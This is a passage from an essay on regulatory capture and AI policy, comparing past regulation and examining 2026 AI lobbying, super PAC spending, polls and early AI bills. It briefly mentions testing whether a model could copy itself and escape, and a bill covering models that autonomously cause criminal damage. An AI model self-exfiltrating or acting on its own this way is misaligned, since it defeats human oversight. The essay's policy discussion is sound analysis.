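where α is the chance of approving a useless drug, β is the chance of rejecting an effective one, c₁ is the harm from side effects and c₂ is the harm from the disease. The halves reflect an assumption that a drug entering the final trial is as likely to work as not. A more lenient threshold raises α and lowers β, so the best threshold depends on how bad the disease is.

The working paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) measures harm on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). It sets the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 for every disease. The harm of rejecting a good drug is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, about ten times as high, but only 0.05 for prostate cancer, so there approving a useless drug is the worse mistake. Isakov and colleagues' best significance threshold is 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic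 cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

The working paper covers 25 deadly diseases. The FDA's usual threshold is too strict for 20 of them and too lenient for the other five. Those five, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease, account for about three quarters of all the cases. Whether the FDA is too strict or too lenient therefore depends on which disease a patient has.

These thresholds depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. A toxic cancer drug and a mild blood pressure pill don't do equal harm, and the chance that a drug works varies a lot. The analysis also ignores how companies would respond. If a trial costs C and approval would bring in revenue of R, a company will test a drug it knows is useless whenever α × R > C. With a $50 million trial and $1 billion of revenue, any threshold above 5 per cent makes the trial profitable on average. *Incentive-Theoretic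 Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses this reasoning to argue for a threshold of roughly C/4R, or 1.25 per cent in this example. A lenient threshold for pancreatic cancer might attract so many bad drugs that the odds of success would fall below the even odds the analysis assumes.

The FDA has started to allow more flexibility. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the agency's 2026 draft guidance permits some trials that don't fix the rate of false approvals in advance, if the agency and the company agree.

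### Reactors and warheads

The dates don't fit very well with Tabarrok's nuclear precedent, in which a race for bombs accompanied a crackdown on civilian use. The US arsenal peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, when the government was still promoting nuclear power. Congress had limited companies' liability for nuclear accidents in 1957, and one agency both promoted and regulated reactors. Strict rules came mostly in the 1970s, when the number of warheads was falling. Countries also didn't choose one use at the expense of the other. France built both bombs and a large fleet of reactors, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and has never had its own bomb.

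Reactors did become extremely expensive in the US. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied the construction costs of 107 American plants. Engineers usually expect the cost C to fall as total capacity x grows:

C ∝ x^(−b), with a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−b)

The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls each time capacity doubles. For American reactors it was −115 per cent, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Costs rose even when companies built the same design again.

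Eash-Gates and colleagues then split the increase between 1976 and 1987 into 61 kinds of cost. Indirect costs such as engineering services and supervision made up 72 per cent of it. Regulation caused some of these indirect costs, since much of the engineering work consisted of redesigning plants to meet new rules. In its explanation, the Energy Department lists the spread of safety rules, companies' reactions to them, poor planning and low morale, but does not say how much each contributed. In a separate analysis, the cost of the building that contains the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise.

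Comparing countries helps a little. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that the trends varied greatly by country and period. Pielke uses their data in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* to argue that the American increase was a policy choice. South Korea's costs fell by about 40 per cent from its first reactor to its most recent. American reactors under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and finished later cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones. The US often applied new rules to half-built plants, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. South Korea built one design repeatedly, although a scandal over parts certification delayed several plants in 2012.

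Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accuse Lovering and colleagues of cherry-picking data and leaving out interest. A plant that takes 15 years to build accrues far more interest than one that takes five, so including it would make delays look even more expensive, whether regulators or managers caused them.

None of these studies measures what the rules achieved. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to new fire protection rules, and another Cato Institute article accepts that such experience at least partly justifies the rules. According to the article, nobody knows whether the growth in regulation was worth the cost. A full answer would count both the accidents the rules prevented and the deaths from air pollution caused by the coal plants that utilities ran instead. I think the cost data show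 only that changing the rules during construction is very wasteful, even when the rules themselves are sensible.

Tabarrok's account of nuclear weapons also omits the limits that governments accepted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Most other countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, promising not to build them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, and the US and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty.

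The end of the Cold War would have reduced stockpiles even without the treaties, so it is hard to say how much the treaties contributed. The 1987 agreement also collapsed in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads expired in February 2026. Still, governments that cared only about military advantage would not have let foreign inspectors count their missiles. The record supports Tabarrok's claim that states will race, but not the stronger claim that they can't agree to slow down.

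### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they build, fund or permit it. The law doesn't forbid harmful projects, but opponents can sue if the study is inadequate. Tabarrok says the law exempts oil, gas and highways but not solar farms, wind farms or high-speed rail.

He is largely right about oil and gas. In 2005 Congress told agencies to presume that several kinds of drilling on federal land, such as a well at a site drilled within the past five years, need no new review. The Government Accountability Office found that officials used these exemptions for about 6,100 of 22,000 drilling permits between 2006 and 2008. Large solar farms on federal land have had no equivalent exemption.

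However, solar and wind power already had some exemptions when he wrote. The Energy Department exempted small solar projects and installations of a few wind turbines, and about a week after his essay appeared it removed the size limit for solar projects on land that people had already disturbed. Many solar farms stand on private land and need no federal permit, so NEPA doesn't apply to them. His comparison of roads and rail is weaker still. Both have exemptions for minor work, but a new motorway or high-speed line would normally need a full review.

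The litigation data better support the claim that environmental review law favours oil. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University studied 355 large energy and transport projects that completed a full review between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 64 per cent of the solar projects, 50 per cent of the pipelines and 38 per cent of the wind farms. But the sample leaves out every project that avoided a full review, including the exempt oil wells and most solar farms. The data therefore show that large solar projects on sensitive land attract lawsuits, but they don't show that the law as a whole favours oil.

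Lawsuits cause delay even when they fail. The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for faster permits, examined 387 appeals decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 per cent of them, yet an average of 4.2 years passed between the permit or review and the final ruling. These disputes all reached an appeal court, so they probably took longer than most.

Environmental review also affected nuclear power. After a court enforced NEPA strictly in the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, regulators had to change their rules, which affected 88 reactors that companies were planning or building. This is a better example for Tabarrok than high-speed rail, because an environmental law raised the cost of a low-carbon source of energy. Governments can repair a bad procedure, but this repair took half a century. Congress did not set page and time limits for reviews until 2023, changes that Just Security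 mentions in a defence of the law's basic purpose.

### Europe's data law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps halved. They estimated from a model of the market that the law would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third in the long run.

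The estimate is so large because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so losing half of all new apps means losing some that would have become popular. But the app store serves the whole world, so there was no similar group of apps that the law left untouched. Google was also removing apps for its own reasons. And the model puts no value on privacy, so it leaves out any benefit people got from having more of it.

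Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that provide advertising, analytics and other services to more than 27,000 websites. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration, measured by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares, rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained the most.

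This resembles the outcome that public choice theorists expect from classical capture, but the big companies had not asked for the law and had lobbied to weaken it. A rule can help large firms simply because they can comply more easily than small ones. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising vendors. A study that stopped after a month would have overstated the law's harm to competition.

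### Rules that worked

The removal of lead from petrol is one of the clearest regulatory successes. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the industry funded most of the research on its safety for decades, in a long period of corrosive capture. Regulators began to reduce the lead in the 1970s. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol, and by 1991 they had fallen by 78 per cent. Reductions in lead from paint and food cans also contributed, but the timing strongly suggests that the change in petrol had a large effect.

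Removing lead from petrol was politically easier than it looks, because carmakers, a powerful industry, needed unleaded petrol. They were fitting catalytic converters to meet exhaust limits, and lead ruins the converters. Small refiners still won looser lead limits for several years, as they had won favourable terms under the oil import quotas.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a harder test for Tabarrok's argument, because the damage to the ozone layer was global and would mostly affect later generations. Governments agreed to limit them in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

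The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses figures from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to explain why the US supported the Montreal Protocol. The agency expected the treaty to cost the US $21 billion and bring it $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If the US had acted alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost, so it had good reason to act whatever other countries did. DuPont, the largest producer, was also well placed to sell substitutes. Even so, most of the benefits would arrive long after the politicians had left office, so short terms did not prevent action when it was cheap.

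The EPA estimated that the Clean Air Act of 1970 produced $22 trillion in benefits up to 1990, at a cost of about $0.5 trillion. The EPA is not a neutral judge of its own work, and its estimate assumes that states and companies would have done nothing more without the law. But the lowest benefit in its range was $5.6 trillion, and even that figure would have to be more than ten times too high for the costs to exceed the benefits.

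Interest groups still shaped the Clean Air Act. Old power plants escaped the strictest limits, which gave companies a reason to keep them running. In 1977 Congress changed the rules so that new coal plants had to install scrubbers even if they burned cleaner western coal. This protected mining jobs in the east. The law had the support of both Yandle's bootleggers and his Baptists, and the public still gained enormously, so evidence of capture is not enough to show that a law did net harm.

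The chance of dying on a commercial flight worldwide fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Better engines and navigation explain some of this, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. But the US removed its controls on fares and new airlines from 1978 while keeping its safety rules, and flying continued to get safer. A government can therefore regulate safety without protecting companies from competition. The system also failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, when regulators left much of the safety assessment to Boeing before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

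### Which cases resemble AI

Tabarrok thinks NEPA is a good comparison because many AI safety proposals would require permits for models. The EU's data law is closer to AI regulation in subject, and aviation rules are closer in their concern with accidents. The table compares the cases on three features that probably affected how well the rules worked.

| Case | Approval before use | Could regulators measure the harm? | Was there a good substitute? |
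|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes | Partly, through trials | Often not |
| Reactors | Yes | Hardly, because accidents are rare | Coal and gas, which were dirtier |
| Environmental review | Yes, for federal projects | Varies by project | Varies by project |
| EU data law | Usually not | Hardly | Services that use less data |
| Leaded petrol | No | Yes, with blood tests | Yes |
| CFCs | No | Yes, in the atmosphere | Yes, within a few years |
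| Clean Air Act | For large new plants | Yes, in the air | Yes, cleaner fuels and filters |
| Aviation | Yes | Yes, by counting crashes | Not for long journeys |

Suppose someone counts drugs, reactors and environmental review as failures and aviation as a success. Rules that require approval then succeed in one case out of four, while the three pollution laws all succeed. If she gives the approval cases a weight of w, her forecast for an AI rule is

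w × 1/4 + (1 − w) × 1

A weight of 80 per cent gives a 40 per cent chance of success, and a weight of 20 per cent gives an 85 per cent chance. If she decides that drug regulation was a success, the 40 per cent chance rises to 60 per cent. The facts about AI are the same in all three calculations. Eight famous cases can't support a precise forecast, because people remember the best and worst laws and forget the rest.

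The cases are more useful when compared, feature by feature, with a particular AI rule. A rule against fraud or cyberattacks could show results within a few years, as the limits on lead did. A rule against misalignment is more like one against reactor accidents, because if no catastrophe happens, nobody can easily tell whether the rule prevented one or was unnecessary. Neither kind of AI rule can rely on a substitute as convenient as unleaded petrol was for leaded.

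In reply to Tabarrok, tlevin also listed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounts, as a success. Economists still argue about whether its benefits exceed its costs.

Mjreard's example of German solar research is a good reason to join a debate that worse lobbies will join anyway. But the example concerns public spending, which threatened no company's existing business. A rule that restricts AI developers will meet more resistance and give other groups more to exploit.

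Tabarrok's answer is that even specific advocacy can spill over, as he thinks it did when environmentalists won NEPA. A campaign is worthwhile if

g × B > h × H

where g is the increase in the chance of a good rule, B is the benefit of that rule, h is the increase in the chance of a bad one, and H is the harm the bad one would do. Suppose a campaign adds two percentage points to the chance of a rule worth $10 billion, for an expected gain of $200 million. If it also adds one point to the chance of a rule that would do $30 billion of harm, the expected loss is $300 million and the campaign is a mistake. If it adds only half a point, the loss is $150 million and the campaign is worthwhile.

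Tabarrok and his critics therefore disagree mainly about h. They can't determine h from the history of NEPA, because they would need to know what Congress would have passed in 1969 if environmentalists had asked for something narrower or had not campaigned at all.

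## Lobbying records, public comments and opinion polls

Public records show who is trying to influence AI rules now. US agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, lobbyists report their spending every quarter, and most political committees name their donors. These records cover organised groups much better than the general public, whose views appear mainly in polls and in the results of the November 2026 elections.

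### Comments to federal agencies

Before a US agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. Rich companies could exploit this by sending so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 dockets, the public files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter.

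Businesses sent more of these comments than any other group, but at equal length they supplied less evidence than any other kind of organisation. Tran and colleagues estimate that a comment of typical length cited about four sources if it came from a business and about ten if it came from a university. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. Firms may write informally and leave the legal case to their associations.

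Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems right given their data, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer that describes an unpublished test of its own model cites nothing, yet the agency may learn more from that description than from ten references. The business category also includes commenters other than AI developers.

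The risk may come from a few very active organisations rather than industry as a whole. Of 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

Members of the public also wrote to the agencies, but most of their comments were easy to ignore. Tran and colleagues dropped 10,452 of the 13,698 comments they started with, or 76 per cent, because they were shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote about four fifths of these short comments, and nearly all the rest were form letters. Earlier research found that mass campaigns of this kind have little measurable effect on final rules. Short comments are roughly what the theory of lobbying predicts when each person has little at stake, because a paragraph takes a few minutes to write and a documented comment can take days.

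### What experts and journalists report

Much lobbying leaves no public record, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who might have seen it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

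Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, the outcome Stigler's theory emphasises. One of the three thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars, presumably because the cost keeps most rivals out anyway. The table lists the channels of influence the experts named most often, along with donations.

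| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that rules would let China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians deferring to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |
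| Donations and gifts | 4 | Backing candidates who oppose regulation |

These numbers measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works. Wei and colleagues also showed their interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. Although the experts were very worried about industry influence, most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

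In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues call capture an emergency. They coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. That total depends heavily on which articles they read, so it does not show that capture is everywhere. They took 25 from a collection of stories about capture that researchers had assembled. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits, filtered by words in their titles such as "antitrust", "regulation" and the names of technology companies. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. For officials moving between government and industry, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent.

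The definition is also very broad, since it includes breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do. A company that infringes copyright has not necessarily influenced a rule or its enforcement. Two people coded the 100 articles separately, then discussed their differences and settled on final labels. In the separate coding, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

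Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the extent of regulatory capture. Doing so would require a sample of regulatory decisions, including ones that journalists did not cover, and a way to tell which ones industry had changed. Their study is more useful as a list of tactics to look for.

### Federal lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $4.7 million in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

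Older technology companies still spend more than AI labs. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, says that Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, much as in earlier years. It also reports that Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts the first-quarter total for a wider group of technology, social media and AI interests at $20 million.

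The companies' aims are harder to determine, because American lobbyists must list the bills and subjects they worked on, but not which side they took or how their fees were divided between subjects. Nvidia probably spent some of its money lobbying on chip export rules, and Meta some of its money on rules about children and social media. According to digi.no, the leading AI companies are trying to limit regulation and influence the rules on data centres and the control of advanced models. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Public positions are not a reliable guide either, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

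### Groups that AI threatens

Ball predicted that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would put more pressure on an AI regulator than AI companies would. Lobbying disclosures can't show whether this is true. The American Medical Association spends around $20 million a year on federal lobbying, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of 2026. But doctors lobby heavily over what public health insurance pays them, and nobody outside the association can tell how much of the money went to lobbying on AI. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120 per cent in 2023, with industry hiring 85 per cent of them. That count includes businesses of all kinds under "industry", so it doesn't separate companies that sell AI from those that feel threatened by it.

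Artists provide the clearest example from the federal dockets. In one set of form letters that Tran and colleagues found, an animator and the owner of a small animation business used almost the same words to say that AI systems had taken their work without consent or payment. They were defending existing copyright law against AI companies' request for special treatment in the form of exceptions. Tran and colleagues removed such duplicates from their analysis, so their results provide little evidence about this kind of campaign.

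Other threatened groups have focused on state governments, and federal records don't cover lobbying there. The Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, has campaigned in California for a rule requiring a human in heavy driverless lorries. Social workers in Illinois supported the state's 2025 ban on AI therapy. Both rules would protect jobs and have a plausible safety argument, as Yandle would expect.

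Lawyers may not need to spend much on lobbying, because states already forbid unlicensed people from practising law, and lawyers can often use that rule against a new AI service. Low spending today can therefore reflect protection that a profession won a century ago. Tabarrok's prediction about organised groups has some support, but mostly from professional licensing and copyright. There is much less evidence that these groups care about rules on testing frontier models, where most of the visible lobbying comes from developers and safety advocates.

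### Spending on the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Some also spent on state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

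The AI industry split between two super PAC networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave another $25 million. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

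The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on frontier developers, was running for Congress. The table shows that primary and four general election races.

| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, primary | Over $8.1m against Bores | About $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
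| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Graham, with a pro-data-centre group | – | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $0.26m for Moskowitz | $0.86m for Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | $0.59m for Flint | – | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.27m for Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Other totals differ because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI developers and leading figures gave over $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without naming their donors. Much of that money may not have gone to federal races or been spent at all. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counts only direct spending on candidates by pro-AI groups, which came to just over $29 million.

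I think most of the money was given to secure fewer or weaker rules, since three gifts to Leading the Future alone totaled $75 million. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes this side's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who push them. But the other side also had substantial money. Public First spent nearly twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him, so the head of one AI safety group was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money" was against regulation.

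Describing these positions as support for more or fewer rules is also too simple. Leading the Future wants a federal law, because a mild national standard that overrides state laws could benefit developers more than having no federal law. If the state laws benefit the public, this is an attempt at corrosive capture through legislation.

Anthropic's support for stronger rules could be an attempt at classical capture, but the New York law makes that less likely because it applies to Anthropic and exempts most smaller companies. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested a subtler motive: large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that competitors have to adopt them while the large companies change very little. Donation records can't show whether a company is acting from this motive, sincere concern or both.

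### Why spending and access do not prove influence

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finds that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million on candidates who lost.

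A committee's overall success rate is

W = (S + C) / (s + c)

where s and c are the numbers of safe and competitive races it enters, and S and C are the numbers it wins. White's figures give (74 + 10)/(74 + 18), or 91 per cent. If Fairshake had written small cheques to another 68 certain winners, its rate would have risen to 95 per cent without changing who sits in Congress. This matters for AI because, according to Campaign Legal Center, the AI donors are closely following the cryptocurrency industry's model. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

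Even a win in a close race isn't proof of influence over policy. The influence of a campaign on a law is

I = P(law | campaign) − P(law | no campaign)

and only one of the two situations ever happens. Suppose donors spend $5 million on a senator who was 90 per cent likely to vote their way. If she does, they have changed her vote with a probability of at most 10 per cent, although the records will show a large donation followed by a favourable vote. Donors often choose people who already agree with them. Rouhandeh thinks the money for Darline Graham in South Carolina reflected an industry desperate to keep its allies, more than any outstanding service from her.

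An industry's political defeats are weak evidence that it lacks influence, for similar reasons. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and the results a few weeks later seemed to confirm it. But a state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores may quietly drop her own AI bill, an effect of the money that no filing would record. White similarly argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress came from fear of its super PACs, and that the losses have reduced that fear.

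Counts of meetings or cited comments also can't show whether a group influenced a rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials acknowledge powerful commenters to protect a rule in court while still doing what they had planned. Other research finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, so comments are not always ignored.

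The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why companies spent so little on politics if political favours were worth so much. The same puzzle applies to AI. If a federal law would save developers $1 billion, a $30 million campaign would pay for itself if it made the law three percentage points more likely. One might expect companies with this much at stake to spend far more than $7.5 million a quarter on lobbying. Perhaps extra lobbying achieves little, or perhaps a small amount is enough because politicians already care about the industry's jobs and investment. Most of the channels of influence that Wei and colleagues' experts worried about, such as executives' status and the fear of losing to China, cost very little.

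Finally, showing that a company influenced a regulator does not prove capture. A company that persuades an agency to correct a mistake in a draft rule has influenced it and helped the public. But people disagree more about what helps the public in AI than in most other fields. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

### What voters want

Americans are worried about AI and mostly want rules. In a CNN poll from September 2026 that Rouhandeh cites, over 75 per cent had fears or concerns about AI's growth. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 per cent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only 9 per cent preferred speed. The Gallup question is better than most because it includes a trade-off, though respondents give up nothing by accepting a hypothetical delay.

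In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 62 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, though that may have changed since. Yet 58 per cent worried more that regulation would not go far enough, against 21 per cent who worried more that it would go too far. A similar share, 59 per cent, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

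Tabarrok could cite the lack of confidence as support, but the public may not share his reasons. A person who expects officials to be too soft on AI companies would give Pew the same answer as a person who expects them to restrict a useful technology too much. The 58 per cent figure suggests that the first view is more common, so many voters seem to fear corrosive capture.

In 2026 this worry was mostly about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. Seven in ten Americans opposed building them in their communities, according to Rouhandeh. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of November voters opposed them. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by 4.4 percentage points.

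The size of AI's effect on the results is less certain. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres influenced key races as the Democrats won control of Congress. Exit polls by CBS News (2026) suggest that economic issues hurt the Republicans most. The two explanations overlap, because many people blame data centres for their electricity bills.

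A strong majority on an issue can still have a small effect on an election. Suppose 70 per cent of voters oppose a data centre, and one in 50 of them switches from a candidate to her rival because she supports it. She loses 1.4 per cent of the vote to her rival, so the gap moves by 2.8 points. That would decide a very close race, but not the one in South Carolina.

### Whether voters are rationally ignorant

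Rationally ignorant voters can still have strong opinions, so polls about fear and approval don't test the theory. A better test would be to ask people what a law like New York's requires, or which network paid for the advertisement they just saw. I don't have that evidence, but I would guess that very few voters could answer.

The data centre votes fit the theory better than they may seem to. If a new data centre added $15 a month to a household's electricity bill, the household would lose $180 a year, about 25 times as much as each consumer lost in the earlier example of the lawyers' rule. The building is also visible, and neighbours who oppose it can tell one another about it for free. A ballot measure makes the voter's decision even easier because it covers one subject, whereas a vote for a candidate covers taxes, abortion, war and everything else. "Data Center Darline" is the sort of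 cue that a voter can use without reading any policy.

But the theory does less well at predicting the power of organised money. A forecaster who followed Olson and looked mainly at the super PACs would have been badly wrong about data centres in 2026. On 26 October, Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in the bank and had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. A large group can evidently punish politicians when the burden is local and easy to see, even if most of its members know little about the details.

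Misalignment has none of these advantages. Voters can't see it or find it on a bill, and candidates who disagree about power prices may say much the same things about safety. In the New York primary, Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, also campaigned on AI safety. That made it hard for voters to express a view on the subject through the race, and hard to infer their view from the result. The two campaigns do suggest that both men thought the position was popular, at least among Democrats in Manhattan. Politicians now have some electoral reason to talk about catastrophic risk, but a much stronger one to act on electricity prices.

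## How AI bills changed on the way to becoming law

Successive drafts of a bill show what its opponents and supporters managed to change, so they can be used to test four predictions from Tabarrok's argument and the theory of corrosive capture, which he leaves out. The predictions are that AI bills will acquire barriers that protect large developers from small rivals, that the industry will succeed in weakening the bills, that other organised groups will turn them towards their own concerns, such as jobs and royalties, and that legislators will neglect misalignment.

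Sponsors often ask for more than they expect to get, so a bill that gets weaker is not proof of corrosive capture. Looking at which provisions lawmakers cut and who wanted them cut is more informative.

### Jobs and royalties in 2023

Tabarrok's main example of diversion is a US Senate subcommittee's hearing with Sam Altman on 16 May 2023. He thinks it convinced people only of "the power of AI fear for their own pet projects".

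The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), only partly supports him. Senator Blumenthal called the loss of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare" in his opening statement, before Altman spoke, so his concern about jobs did not come from Altman's testimony. In the same statement, Blumenthal proposed requiring AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, which many safety advocates also wanted.

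Other senators did raise the concerns of organised groups. Senator Blackburn had used ChatGPT to write lyrics in the style of Garth Brooks and asked who owned the rights to such material (WorkLife, 2023). Altman answered that creators "need to benefit from this technology". He told Blumenthal that AI would affect jobs and that dealing with this would take "mostly action by government" (CNN, 2023).

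Misalignment also came up when Senator Kennedy asked Altman what rules he would write. Altman proposed independent audits, an agency to license the most capable models, and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023) notes that Senators Durbin and Graham also discussed a national regulator. Altman, the head of the leading company, was requesting licensing, the control over entry that Stigler expected industries to seek. But he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train such models, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*.

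Congress created neither the agency nor the royalties. In September 2025 Blumenthal and Senator Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing, including for loss of control. It has not passed. Tabarrok had used Blumenthal as an example of how politicians would turn AI safety into something else, but this bill addresses misalignment.

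### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as well as models of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to establish that it could not have hazardous capabilities. Otherwise the developer had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and certify its compliance to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

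The hazards in the bill included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million of damage, and the same amount of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. The last of these meant that the bill covered misalignment from the start.

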